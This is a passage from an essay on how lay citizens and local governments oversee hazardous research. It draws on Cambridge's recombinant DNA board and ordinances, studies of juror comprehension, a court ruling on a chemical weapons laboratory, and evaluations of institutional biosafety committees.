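If jurors get lost in difficult evidence, agreement should fall as the evidence becomes more complex. Eisenberg and colleagues asked both judges and jurors to rate complexity, and these are the rates of agreement:

| Complexity of the evidence | Trials as the judge rated them | Trials as the jury rated them |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 131 of 172 (76%) | 38 of 45 (84%) |
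| Medium | 84 of 104 (81%) | 161 of 214 (75%) |
| High | 7 of 13 (54%) | 13 of 16 (81%) |

Complexity explains little of the disagreement overall. The 7 out of 13 in the bottom row is still a concern, because a hearing on gene splicing would surely belong in that row, but thirteen trials are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Agreement is also a generous measure of competence, because some of it happens by chance. The statistician Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculated that judges and juries who decided independently, each convicting as often as they actually did, would have agreed 62 percent of the time. He then estimated accuracy from agreement. If judge and jury are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right or both be wrong with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement was 77 percent once Spencer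 left out the deadlocked juries, which gives a *p* of about 0.87. The true figure is probably lower, because a judge and jury who hear the same misleading witness will tend to make the same mistake. Juries in these trials therefore probably got at least one verdict in eight wrong, though the trials were not a random sample and the rate elsewhere could differ.

These studies compare two kinds of lay person, because judges are mostly amateurs on scientific questions too. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* quotes the observation that most judges lack a scientific background and are uneasy about assessing scientific evidence by themselves. Nobody knows how either group would have compared with a panel of microbiologists.

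Juries acquitted against the judge's view in 19 percent of trials and convicted against it in 6 percent, so jurors seem to want more proof than judges do. In Cambridge the burden of proof was on the universities, so a board that also wanted more proof would be more likely to refuse safe work than to approve dangerous work.

### How much people learn

*Science in the jury box*, by Hans, Kaye and colleagues, describes a videotaped mock trial in Delaware that tested how well 480 people from a jury pool understood expert testimony about mitochondrial DNA, a small, separate set of genes that laboratories can use to link a hair to a suspect. The jurors sat in 60 groups of eight, and some could send questions through the judge to a DNA expert, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* They understood the evidence moderately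 well, although some misdefined mitochondrial DNA or drew the wrong conclusion about its relevance to the case.

Comprehension was higher after deliberation and among jurors with more education. The Australian review *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials* concludes that education mattered more, and that deliberation does not adequately correct misunderstanding. If so, the Cambridge board, which included several professionals, had an advantage over a randomly chosen group of residents. A city that wants a representative board may have to accept somewhat weaker comprehension or spend more time and money on teaching.

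Organisers of larger citizen panels on technical subjects have measured how participants' opinions change. Between 1996 and 1998 eight Texas electricity companies invited random samples of their customers to weekends of briefing and discussion, using a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. On average, the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent. In 2017 the South Korean government asked a panel of citizens, drawn at random with quotas for characteristics such as age and sex, whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. In the opening survey about 37 percent of respondents favoured finishing them, 28 percent favoured stopping and the rest were undecided. After about a month of study, the 471 citizens who completed the process voted 59.5 to 40.5 percent to finish, and their scores on factual questions also rose.

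These panels show that ordinary people will learn about a dull or difficult subject and change their minds, but not that their new opinions were better. There is no agreed correct answer to how much to pay for wind power, and a skilful presentation could also have changed their minds.

### Does the better speaker win?

Many people distrust hearings because they seem to reward polish. The Cambridge case can't test this, because the supporters of the research had both the smoother argument and the existing data on their side. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) offers a better test, an experiment that separated the quality of the evidence from the quality of the witness.

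In one experiment, 192 students, in 32 juries of six, heard a recorded trial about whether industrial chemicals had caused a worker's cancer. One expert relied on a sound, peer-reviewed study in rats with a control group, and the other relied on a study that had neither peer review nor a control group. The experts had similar credentials and fees, and the two actors who voiced them swapped roles between juries. Every jury heard lawyers attack the experts' qualifications and pay. Half the juries also heard a cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weaker study.

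That second cross-examination made a large difference. Jurors who heard it were more confident in the better-supported verdict, and deliberation then increased their confidence further. When the lawyers attacked only credentials and pay, deliberation did not reliably help, and jurors who disliked hard thinking tended to become less accurate. The jurors mostly discussed the research itself. Of their 1,642 comments about the experts, 80 percent concerned the substance of the research and only 30 comments concerned a witness's personality or manner.

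Whole juries still did poorly, with only 13 of the 32 agreeing on the verdict that the better study supported. About a fifth ran out of time, so roughly as many juries were unanimous for the wrong side as for the right one. The jurors were students with half an hour to deliberate, whereas the Cambridge board had four months, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that lay people will recognise the better evidence. Who presents the evidence can also matter. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* reports that dislikeable experts are less persuasive, and *The Message or the Messenger* describes a bias in favour of experts with degrees from prestigious universities. In a dispute about Harvard and MIT, the second bias would favour the applicants.

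Step 3 therefore needs a condition. Lay people can learn enough from a contested hearing if someone there is able and willing to criticize the research itself. Cambridge met this condition because Wald, Hubbard and King were biologists who opposed the work. A board that hears only from the applicant's scientists and anxious neighbours does not meet it.

### Sheep, sewers and kinds of expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe more exactly what lay people can and cannot learn about a field in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) and *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). People with contributory expertise can do the field's work. People with interactional expertise can't, but they have spent enough years among practitioners to discuss it as an insider would. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, and he tested himself by answering seven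 questions about the subject that a physicist also answered. Of nine specialists who compared the two sets of answers, seven could not tell which was which and two thought Collins was the physicist.

The Cambridge members would presumably have failed that test even after about a hundred hours of testimony and deliberation. But they could use what Collins and Evans call meta-expertise, the ability to judge experts without sharing the experts' knowledge. Much of it is ordinary social skill, such as noticing that a witness has dodged a question. Park and Thacher argued in 1977 that government officials already settle science policy this way, by relying on experts they find credible. They thought the public could do the same by asking what each expert stands to gain, but conceded that an expert with admirable politics is not necessarily more reliable about the facts.

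Collins and Evans would accept the argument for lay review only up to step 3. They think people with relevant expertise should make the technical part of a decision, and the wider public should have a say on the political part. But they count some people without degrees as experts, and their favourite example is a group of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England.

Brian Wynne, another sociologist, interviewed the farmers after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, when rain deposited radioactive caesium on their hills. In June the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area, expecting the caesium to become harmless to the sheep within three weeks. Its scientists had based this estimate on clay soils, which bind caesium and keep plants from absorbing it. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, the grass kept absorbing caesium and the sheep kept eating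 the grass. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

The farmers could not have corrected the soil chemistry, but they knew about sheep and hills. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a clay mineral spread on the ground would absorb the caesium, the farmers said that sheep used to open hillsides would lose condition in a pen and spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the trial for much the same reason. When an adviser suggested feeding the sheep straw, the farmers reacted with disbelief, because hill sheep won't eat it. Officials also told farmers to keep lambs in the valleys for longer, which would have used up grass that the farms needed later in the year.

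A similar case arose in Cambridge in 1980, when Biogen, a biotechnology company, wanted to open a laboratory in East Cambridge. In December, its president met a reconvened Cambridge review board. Scheffler recounts that many homes and businesses around the site drained into wooden sewer pipes more than a hundred years old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Nobody could yet tell the board whether the laboratory would connect to these pipes or to concrete ones. If it used the wooden ones, organisms in its waste might eventually reach neighbours' basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste on site before releasing it.

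Knowledge of molecular biology would not have revealed those pipes. The NIH Guidelines dealt with conditions inside the laboratory and did not mention its surroundings. Scheffler doesn't identify the person who raised the matter. It may have been a resident or a city engineer, and either would have had local knowledge that a national panel of geneticists would probably lack. The worry was also realistic, given how people behave. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president then sampled water from nearby sewer drains. Biogen said the organism was not dangerous.

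### Who decides what to ask

The examples of the farmers and the sewer pipes support only the claim that outsiders can supply facts specialists overlook. A board can do that and still spend its time on a question someone else chose, as the Cambridge board did with Sullivan's question. Park and Thacher admired the board but regretted that it had not examined the likely uses of genetic engineering or who would profit from them. But they thought it would have been "bizarre" for the members to widen the inquiry on their own, with the world watching and no popular movement behind them.

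In 2003, Wynne made a related criticism of Collins and Evans. He argued that they assume everyone already agrees on what the technical question is, when that is often what the dispute is about. If experts are discussing a laboratory's airlocks and a resident asks why it has to be in a crowded city, the resident is raising a different question, not misunderstanding theirs.

This is a serious weakness in lay boards, but specialists are just as prone to it. Park and Thacher report that all the members of the Cambridge board helped define which issues remained unresolved. They noticed that NIH had concentrated on short-term dangers and that some agents might do harm only after many years. They asked the federal government for a national registry of people working with recombinant DNA, so that epidemiologists could track their long-term health.

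At other times, whether the board asked the right question depended on who its members were. During the Biogen review, the board realised late that it had to consider whether the site's zoning allowed such work, after a member who also sat on the city's industrial finance agency asked about it. If that seat had gone to a second engineer, the board might have missed the issue.

### Right by luck

Cambridge Day reported in 2026 that no known public health crisis had come from recombinant DNA research, in Cambridge or anywhere else. The board was therefore right to let the work proceed, but this doesn't show that it could judge the risks, because a board that approved every proposal would have made the same decision.

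The good outcome proves little about how carefully the Cambridge board judged the risks. Suppose a careful board approves 90 percent of safe proposals and 20 percent of dangerous ones, while a lazy board approves everything. Someone who initially thought a board equally likely to be either kind, and then learned only that it had approved one safe proposal, should favor the lazy board by ten to nine. Any credit the Cambridge members deserve must therefore come from their procedure.

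Suppose the same residents, with the same witnesses and rules, had faced an experiment that really was dangerous. In this experiment, a piece of animal DNA would let K-12 settle in the human bowel, where it would slowly produce something that causes cancer.

If some biologist already suspected this, the board would probably have heard about it. Park and Thacher credit much of the board's critical approach to dissenting scientists and technicians around Boston, and the mock trial gave such critics a platform. A board in a town without them might never have heard the warning.

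A hearing could not have found a hazard that nobody suspected, so protection would have depended on the conditions attached to the approval. The requirement for a weakened host would have helped, and checking laboratory workers' intestines for the host would have directly tested whether it survived there, provided that the universities did the checks properly. The rule on reporting unusual illness would have been nearly useless against a cancer that took twenty years to appear. The registry was meant to detect such delayed illness, but Cambridge could only recommend it.

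The procedure also relied on NIH having graded each experiment correctly, because the board's instructions and the weakened-host rule applied to P3 work. If NIH's advisers had wrongly placed the dangerous experiment at P2, it could have gone ahead in an ordinary strain of K-12, with no airlock.

Timing would have mattered as well. In the spring of 1979, the chair of the permanent city committee reported that it was losing so many members that nobody would be left with the standing to enforce the rules. A 1978 ordinance had already repealed those rules by mistake, which came to light only when Biogen sent a letter of inquiry in 1980. The universities still had to follow the NIH Guidelines, but if they had started the dangerous experiment in 1979, no city law would have required them to check whether the bacteria were living in their staff.

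## The legal power of a city over research

A city's authority over research can be anything from a right to comment to the power to shut a laboratory. Different Cambridge bodies and officials have held five kinds of power:

| Power | What its holder can do | Example in Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend something that others may ignore | The review board's report of December 1976 |
| Conditions | Make rules that the work has to follow | The 1977 rule on weakened hosts |
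| Permit | Keep work from starting until the applicant agrees to the rules | The permit system of 1981 |
| Veto | Forbid work that national rules allow | The 1977 ban on work above P3 with EK2 |
| Closure | Stop work that has already begun | The health commissioner's power to close a laboratory that breaks the rules |

A power lower in the table isn't always stronger in practice. For example, an official who can close a laboratory only for breaking the rules can't close one that follows them, no matter how dangerous the neighbours think it is.

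The 1976 moratorium isn't in the table because it was only a request. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Regulatory Environment for Science* (1986), a report for Congress, the council asked Harvard and MIT to hold off and both agreed. Harvard kept building its P3 laboratory, with no assurance that the city would let anyone occupy it. Both universities were ready to go to court if the city prohibited the research or seriously obstructed it.

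### The ordinance of 1977

The council defeated an amendment from Mayor Vellucci that would have banned the research completely, then voted unanimously for the ordinance on February 7, 1977. Dalton reported that Vellucci voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Councillor Ackermann, who had steered the review board's proposals through, thought the city couldn't stop the research anyway. She said scientists who lost their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

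The ordinance's opening provision gave it most of its force by requiring every recombinant DNA experiment in the city to follow the NIH Guidelines. This made the guidelines law for everyone in Cambridge, including companies without federal grants. The council added the rules from the review board's report, and the health commissioner could issue further regulations without returning to the council.

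The City of Cambridge set the fine at $200 a day. A laboratory that broke a rule every day for a year would have owed $73,000, which a large university could have paid. Closure was the serious threat, because the commissioner could close a facility for any violation, and the ordinance did not require a hearing first. Even an insect problem might have led to closure, since P2 and P3 premises had to be effectively free of rodents and insects. This rule had a practical basis. Berger, in *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge*, recounts George Wald's testimony that pesticide-resistant red ants infested Harvard's biology laboratories and had once spread radioactivity around the building after eating the contents of some unwashed flasks.

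The ban on experiments above P3 with EK2 was a veto with no procedure for exceptions. Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, wrote that as far as he knew, no other place in the world had such prohibitions. He was unmoved by biologists who felt handicapped. Scheffler recounts that he saw their lack of safe enough organisms as "a motivation to create them".

Another clause required the new Cambridge Biosafety Committee to review and approve any experiment that NIH moved to a lower containment level than it had set in June 1976. This was the committee's only explicit power of approval. Its other duties were to check proposals against the Guidelines, visit laboratories, read reports from the universities' own committees, give staff a way to report violations, and advise the commissioner.

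The commissioner sat on the committee with a representative of the city's Health Policy Board and at least three people the city manager appointed. Neither the 1977 ordinance nor the present one requires any of them to live in Cambridge or to come from outside biology. The city manager's appointments therefore determine whether the committee is a lay board. The commissioner held the power of closure, so even a committee entirely of residents would have had to persuade an official to use it.

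### A law that nobody was enforcing

In December 1977 the committee was still working out what to do. None of its members had served on the review board, and its chairman, Donald Dressler, asked three people who had served on it for "guidance and help as to what our role should be". Dahl reported their answers in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*. Daniel Hayes thought the universities were responsible for following the Guidelines, and that the committee should inspect laboratories and occasionally sit in on the universities' meetings. Sheldon Krimsky wanted it to promote safety training and explain the research to the public. The ordinance had already given the committee a list of duties, but evidently the members couldn't tell from it how to spend their time.

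The accidental repeal of 1978 and the committee's loss of members by 1979 came at a bad time. NIH relaxed its Guidelines at the end of 1978, when the committee's power to approve experiments under the relaxed rules should have mattered most.

The mistake was easy to miss because the law's absence made little visible difference until a company without federal grants wanted to move in. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1986 that the law had been in effect for three years when Biogen arrived in 1980, and did not mention the repeal. Scheffler, who traces the discovery of the mistake to Biogen's own letter of inquiry, is more convincing on this point.

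### From rules to permits

In April 1981, after talks with Biogen, the council passed a new ordinance by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. It required every institution using recombinant DNA to have a permit, and a separate one for cultures above 10 litres, a scale at which companies begin to develop products. The NIH Guidelines had no matching permit for work at that scale. The ordinance also banned the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into sewers, drains or the air.

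The version that the city now posts, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), keeps the permit system. It differs from the 1977 ordinance in several ways:

| | 1977 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | Committee checks the proposal against the Guidelines | Commissioner issues a yearly permit with the committee's approval |
| Cost of the committee's staff and consultants | City manager provides staff | Permit holders share the cost |
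| Fine | $200 a day | $300 a day for each violation |
| Closure without a prior hearing | For any violation | For a violation that is an immediate and severe threat |
| Forbidden work | Above P3 with EK2 | BL4 |
| NIH relaxes a rule | Committee must approve the affected experiments | Change counts as approved if the commissioner does nothing for sixty days |

The permits cover companies and individuals as well as universities. Applicants must agree in writing to let the committee inspect their facilities and records. They must also send the city the minutes of their internal biosafety committees and report any dangerous release within 24 hours. The committee can hire professional help at the permit holders' expense. It therefore has better information and access to expertise than it had in 1977.

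The city's power to punish has weakened. The fine rose from $200 to $300 between 1977 and 1993, but prices more than doubled, so the new fine was worth less than the old one. Except in an emergency, the commissioner can revoke a permit or refuse to renew it only after a hearing, and only if the commissioner and the committee both find that the holder has materially broken the rules. The ordinance sets only minimum conditions for a permit, which probably leaves some room to refuse a new applicant. But a company that already has a permit and follows the rules will keep its permit, even if all its neighbours want the company to leave.

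The last row of the table shows what may be the most important change for a committee that has already stopped functioning once. In 1977, the stricter rule stayed in place if the committee did nothing, but under the 1993 ordinance, the looser rule takes effect if the commissioner does nothing.

### Public health and free inquiry

American states have a general power to protect health and safety, called the police power, and Massachusetts passes much of it on to local boards of health. A board can make reasonable health regulations and prohibit trades that may harm the inhabitants, so a city can act on recombinant DNA before anyone is hurt. In Cambridge the health commissioner holds these powers under state law, so the accidental repeal of 1978 did not remove them. Chalfen could have issued an emergency regulation if he had known he needed one.

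Scientists objected that such powers threatened free inquiry. David Baltimore warned that America might fall "under the fist of orthodoxy", and the president of Columbia University was reminded of Galileo and the Inquisition. Berger, an assistant attorney general of New York, took the objection seriously in 1978, when no court had decided whether the First Amendment protects scientific research. But Berger argued that an experiment is partly conduct, and that governments can regulate conduct even when it also expresses something.

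Berger borrowed a test from a 1968 Supreme Court case about a protester who burned his draft card. A regulation can stand if it meets four conditions:

1. The government has the constitutional power to make it.
2. It serves an important public interest.
3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
4. It restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

The Cambridge rules on weakened hosts and airlocks would pass fairly easily, because they left researchers free to publish, argue and do most of their experiments. The ban on higher-risk work is a closer case under the last condition, since stricter containment might have protected residents without a ban. A ban intended to stop people learning how to redesign living things would fail the third condition. Berger also thought society could forbid conduct it considered immoral, which is harder to reconcile with the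 third condition if that conduct is the pursuit of an idea.

Cambridge never had to settle the extent of its legal power over research, because Sullivan had limited the review board to public health, where the city's legal authority was strongest.

Berger thought funding decisions threatened scientific freedom more than safety laws did. In 1975 the federal government provided $3 billion of the $4.6 billion the country spent on health research, and officials can end a line of work by declining to fund it, without banning anything. The American Civil Liberties Union began drafting a policy on scientific inquiry in 1977 and still had not agreed on the wording when the Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1986.

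### Nerve agents beside Route 2

Nobody challenged the recombinant DNA ordinances in court. The legal test of the city's power came from Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that had spent more than $750,000 on a Cambridge laboratory for highly toxic chemicals. The firm was testing small quantities of chemical weapons there under Department of Defense contracts, partly to find better ways to detect and destroy them. The laboratory was beside a highway, within several hundred feet of homes and shops.

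In January 1983 the firm told Cambridge's city manager, police and fire chief about the laboratory. It asked them to keep quiet to avoid attracting vandals or terrorists, and they did. That autumn it made the same request in neighbouring Arlington, where the town manager decided to raise the matter with the elected selectmen. The newspapers soon reported it, which is how Cambridge residents learned about the laboratory.

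The council voted to create an advisory committee, and members asked the firm to pause, as the universities had in 1976. The firm refused a general pause because it had a contract to fulfil. On March 13, 1984, Chalfen banned the testing, storage, transport and disposal of five agents in the city, including sarin and mustard, until he had reviewed two studies. A judge blocked the order within days, and the city couldn't enforce it for most of the next seventeen months.

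Krimsky chaired the advisory committee. Ten of its sixteen members had advanced degrees in relevant fields, so it was not a lay board. It concluded that a release was "unlikely but not impossible". The city's consultant had estimated that if 100 millilitres of sarin escaped suddenly as a gas, between 10 and 30 members of the public might be within lethal range. Most of the committee thought the risk of any such work unacceptable, and in September 1984 Chalfen made the ban permanent.

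The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, upheld the commissioner by four votes to one in *Arthur D. Little, Inc. vs. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985). The majority considered three claims of preemption, the legal term for federal authority overriding the city's.

Arthur D. Little argued that the Constitution gives national defence to the federal government. The judges agreed, but they saw no sign that the ban would affect defence more than indirectly, since the military could test elsewhere, including on its own bases. The firm replied that every other city might pass the same ban. The judges thought this too hypothetical, because only one other city had considered the problem.

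The firm also pointed to federal laws on chemical weapons research. None of these laws required anyone to do the work in Cambridge, and the judges found no sign that Congress had meant federal law alone to govern the subject. Finally, the firm claimed that its contracts overrode the ban. The judges accepted that it couldn't both fulfill the contracts and obey the ban, but they would not let a government department exempt its contractors from local health rules by signing a contract.

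The court held that Chalfen did not have to hold a hearing, make findings of fact or give reasons. Deciding a particular party's rights usually requires a hearing, but the court treated the ban as a general rule. Arthur D. Little was the only firm in Cambridge doing the work, but the ban applied to anyone who might try it. The judges cited a 1946 case in which the court had upheld a city's ban on painting trucks. The firm still had ways to fight an order, including a jury trial, which it had failed to request in time. It could also recover damages if it won.

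A city therefore needs less justification to ban a kind of work than to revoke one laboratory's permit. The court would uphold a general ban if the need for it was "fairly debatable", and the challenger had to show that no conceivable ground supported it.

Justice Lynch, the dissenter, thought this gave officials far too much freedom. Chalfen had issued the ban before obtaining the studies, which assumed larger quantities than the firm had promised to keep. When the firm complained, Chalfen answered that other laboratories might use more, although neither study had looked at any other laboratory. Lynch wanted the city to produce enough evidence to persuade a reasonable person.

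Lynch had the better argument about the quality of the evidence. The majority's strongest point was that judges are worse placed than a health commissioner to decide what risk a neighbourhood should bear. The ruling secures a city board's authority but does almost nothing to ensure that the board is competent, so an official could ban harmless research on thin evidence and probably win in court.

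Some members of the advisory committee had opposed the work because they thought all chemical weapons research was immoral, but the city's lawyers argued only on health and safety grounds. The committee also proposed a broader law requiring users of certain highly toxic substances to get the commissioner's approval, but the city had not acted on it by early 1986.

### Other towns, and Congress

Scheffler credits the ruling with strengthening the basis for laws on recombinant DNA in Massachusetts, and found that officials in Boston and Somerville had been unsure whether they could legally regulate it.

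The Office of Technology Assessment counted thirteen communities with recombinant DNA laws by 1986. Ten were in Massachusetts, including Belmont, where Ackermann had expected the basement experiments. The others were Princeton in New Jersey, and Berkeley and Emeryville in California. Berkeley copied parts of the Cambridge ordinance word for word. Waltham, near Boston, banned the use of human subjects in recombinant DNA experiments. When Emeryville adopted its rules, the biotechnology company Cetus stayed there, hoping the town would not enforce them. By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own rules.

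The states did less. Maryland made the NIH Guidelines binding on everyone. New York's legislature passed a licensing bill, but the governor vetoed it after universities and scientists lobbied against it. The bill was also badly drafted. Someone had dropped the phrase "in a cell free environment" from its definition of the regulated work, so it might have covered experiments that relied on bacteria exchanging genes naturally.

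Congress could have replaced all these laws with a single one. Senator Edward Kennedy's 1977 bill would have created a national safety commission that included non-scientists and required lay members on the committee at each licensed institution. It would also have left cities fairly free to set stricter standards. Scientists liked the leading House bill better. That bill, from Representative Paul Rogers, required no lay members. Many biologists wanted no federal law, but some of them still preferred one to different rules in every town. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University predicted "chaos, confusion," and ultimately hypocrisy if local rules multiplied.

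Neither bill passed. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and newer evidence suggested that the hazards were smaller than people had feared. By defeating the bills, the scientists also removed the most likely source of preemption. NIH had no authority to override a city.

### If NIH replaces its Guidelines

Cambridge relies on NIH for most of the technical content of its law, including which experiments need which precautions. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) announced a draft biosafety policy that would replace the Guidelines once final. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) indicates that the new policy would cover research on "biohazards". The comment period closed on October 19.

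Under the Cambridge ordinance, if NIH should "discontinue or abolish its guidelines", the version then in effect remains law in the city. But the ordinance also defines the guidelines to include later "amendments, revisions or substitutions". A policy that replaces the guidelines could count as either abolishing them or substituting for them.

If the change counts as abolition, Cambridge will keep the old Guidelines. Universities with NIH grants would then have to follow the new policy to keep their funding and the old rules to comply with city law, while a company with no federal money would have to follow only the old rules. NIH would presumably stop updating the old text, so the city would have to decide how it applied to new techniques and organisms. The committee can hire experts and charge permit holders for them, but this would be much more work than it does now.

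Substitution is the more natural reading, because NIH intends to keep setting biosafety rules and the abolition clause seems meant for a case in which it stops. Under that reading, the new policy would become the city's rules. The ordinance would still require permits only for recombinant DNA, a term it defines separately. A laboratory growing an unmodified pathogen could therefore fall under NIH's new policy without needing a recombinant DNA permit from Cambridge.

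The council could remove the doubt by amending the ordinance to name the rules it wants. If it does not, and the sixty-day clause applies, the new policy will count as approved unless the commissioner rejects it within that time.

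## Community members on institutional biosafety committees

The biohazards committees that NIH first required in 1976 are now called institutional biosafety committees, or IBCs. If an institution takes NIH money for recombinant DNA work, its researchers need the committee's approval before starting most such experiments. At least two committee members must have no other tie to the institution. About 450 committees had registered with NIH by late 2001, which implies at least 900 seats for outsiders, far more than any city has tried.

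In its original 1976 rules, NIH asked each committee to have, or be able to call on, someone who could judge community attitudes, but it did not reserve seats for outsiders, so a committee made up entirely of employees could comply. Cambridge began requiring an outside member in February 1977. NIH adopted a similar national rule in December 1978, as Talbot, an NIH official, recounts in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. The 1978 rule required each committee to have at least two unaffiliated members to represent "the interests of the surrounding community" in health and environmental matters.

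NIH also enlarged its national advisory committee on recombinant DNA to 25 voting members. At least six of them had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or public health. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, had ordered the agency to add non-scientists. The National Library of Medicine records that Paul Berg was among the scientists who protested, fearing that laymen would not understand the issues.

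### Whom an outsider represents

Someone represents a community on a committee by acting for its interests in a way its members can check and correct. A city councillor does this because voters can complain and elect someone else. The only requirement for an unaffiliated member is to have no job at the institution or other ties to it. A virologist from another university in the city qualifies, even though the laboratory's neighbours may never have heard of this person and could not remove them.

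NIH requires these members to represent the community and to be unaffiliated with the institution, but the institution can easily prove only that they are unaffiliated. The institution also chooses the members, so nobody in the community can enforce the requirement that they represent it.

At a conference that NIH summarised in *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape* (2001), Terry Kwan, a community member of the IBCs at Harvard and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, said institutions should give outside seats to lay people, who challenge assumptions that scientists share. Kwan suggested looking for science teachers and board members of charities. Other participants agreed that scientists should not fill all the outside seats and that each committee should have at least two.

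Kwan's ideal member knew the neighbourhood, understood some statistics and had no "personal agenda". The last condition is reasonable if it keeps out people who have made up their minds, but it could also keep out a resident who is frightened of the laboratory and who may speak for more neighbours than a calm science teacher does. The Cambridge city manager faced the same difficulty in 1976, when he decided not to appoint declared opponents.

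The way institutions recruit outside members makes the problem worse. NIH modelled IBCs on the ethics boards that review research on human subjects, which also have unaffiliated members. A manager at Oregon Health and Science University said in *Public opinion counts when it comes to human subjects*, a trade newsletter article, that existing members of its ethics boards usually help to recruit new ones from among their acquaintances. The university's outside members included a history professor, a minister and a family counsellor. They are lay people in the ordinary sense and may be excellent at the job, but nobody had to ask the community whether it wanted them.

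### From protocol to vote

IBC review begins with a protocol, a written plan of the research. The researcher assesses the risks and proposes a containment level. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired Virginia Tech's IBC, described the next steps in Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). Protocols at Virginia Tech ran 50 to 100 pages. Adelman and the biosafety staff assigned each one to committee members who knew the subject, or sent it to another institution if no member did. At the meeting, the committee considered whether the researcher had the experience, training and laboratory space to do the work safely.

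The committee then sets the containment level and votes. It can approve the work, approve it on conditions or put off the decision until the researcher supplies more information. In a sample entry from NIH's draft template for committee minutes (NIH, 2026), a scientist wants to inject mice with a disabled virus that carries the gene for part of the tetanus toxin. The gene works only in cells that make a particular enzyme, so a worker who slips with the needle should be protected. A sample decision in the template sets containment level 2 for an injection and the next 72 hours, then level 1 for housing the animals, and calls for extra care with needles.

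A committee that handled twenty protocols of 50 to 100 pages each in a year would have 1,000 to 2,000 pages to read. Most members presumably rely on the colleague who studied a protocol closely, and that would rarely be a resident without scientific training.

Outsiders on an IBC have full votes, but NIH fixes their number rather than their share of the seats. Two outsiders make up 40 percent of the smallest permitted committee, which has five members. Columbia University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes* (2026) for a January meeting list 24 people, including a coordinator. If only two of them were outsiders, the rest could outvote them by about eleven to one. Scientists and safety staff usually hold most of the seats, so an IBC is not a lay board.

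### The first studies

Diana Dutton and John Hochheimer published the first detailed evaluation of IBCs in *Nature* in 1982, based on a study of twenty committees in California. Briggle's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, an encyclopedia entry, summarises their findings. The committees varied greatly. Some met so rarely or informally that the researchers doubted these committees could do their job, and many lacked resources. Dutton and Hochheimer thought the idea of joint review by lay and technical people was promising, but concluded that the committees did little to support public participation.

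Philip Bereano reached a similar view in 1984 but put more of the blame on the rules. Scientists had largely written the Guidelines that governed them, and those who used recombinant DNA often dominated the committees. Bereano thought this produced a narrow idea of risk and a general hostility to regulation.

In May 1987 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 registered committees. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987) reports 261 replies, 205 from public-sector bodies (mainly universities bound by the Guidelines) and 56 from private companies. About 76 percent of the chairs said they would definitely or probably keep seats for community members if NIH stopped requiring them.

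The chairs also said whether certain statements were true of the community members on their own committees:

| Statement about community members | Public-sector chairs who agreed | Private-sector chairs who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| They mention the community's concerns | 72% | 82% |
| They suggest worthwhile improvements to the review | 67% | 81% |
| They promote impartial review of colleagues' proposals | 65% | 82% |
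| They sometimes raise scientific issues that insiders would have missed | 42% | 63% |
| They are a valuable way of notifying the community about research | 47% | 42% |
| They have contributed very little | 44% | 32% |
| Explaining technical issues to them takes too much time | 23% | 35% |
| They threaten the security of proprietary information | 4% | 24% |

These answers do not fit together well. Among public-sector chairs, 67 percent credited community members with worthwhile improvements and 44 percent said they contributed very little, so at least a tenth must have agreed with both statements. Some chairs may have been polite about the members in general and franker when a question invited it. GAO's promise of confidentiality would have helped, but the chairs were still judging committees they ran, and nobody asked the community members for their views of the chairs.

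Only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a committee, and most of those had done so voluntarily, so the private-sector answers probably come from the more conscientious companies.

GAO's figures on members' occupations change what the 76 percent means. About 93 percent of public-sector committees met the requirement for two unaffiliated members. But the most common background among outside members was genetic engineering, which chairs rated the least useful for an outsider. Only about a quarter of committees had an outside member from public health, the background chairs rated most useful. Many of the chairs who wanted to keep their outside members therefore wanted to keep geneticists from other institutions.

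The wider public rarely took part in meetings either. A quarter of public-sector committees had not met to discuss recombinant DNA in the previous two years, though some had no such research to discuss. Of the public-sector committees that answered questions about their meetings, 9 percent announced them to the public, and 85 percent said no member of the public had attended in two years. No private-sector committee announced its meetings.

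About 93 percent of public-sector chairs said their committees rarely or never denied approval, and 81 percent said they approved most proposals without changes. Some of the committees' influence may have come before the vote, since 84 percent reported consultations between researchers and a committee member.

### Asking for the minutes

In 2004, Edward Hammond, who ran a watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, tested the rule on public minutes by faxing requests to 390 committees. Many universities declined to share their minutes, and some did not seem to have a working committee. Hammond told Undark that Utah State University, which did research on potential biological weapons, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

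Hammond tried again in 2006, asking every registered IBC for three years of minutes, and gave the results to Congress in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007). From the replies, he selected 100 institutions with laboratories at level 3 or higher. He then searched public databases for federal grants that seemed to need such a laboratory, and looked for each project in the minutes. The minutes showed a review of every grant at only two institutions.

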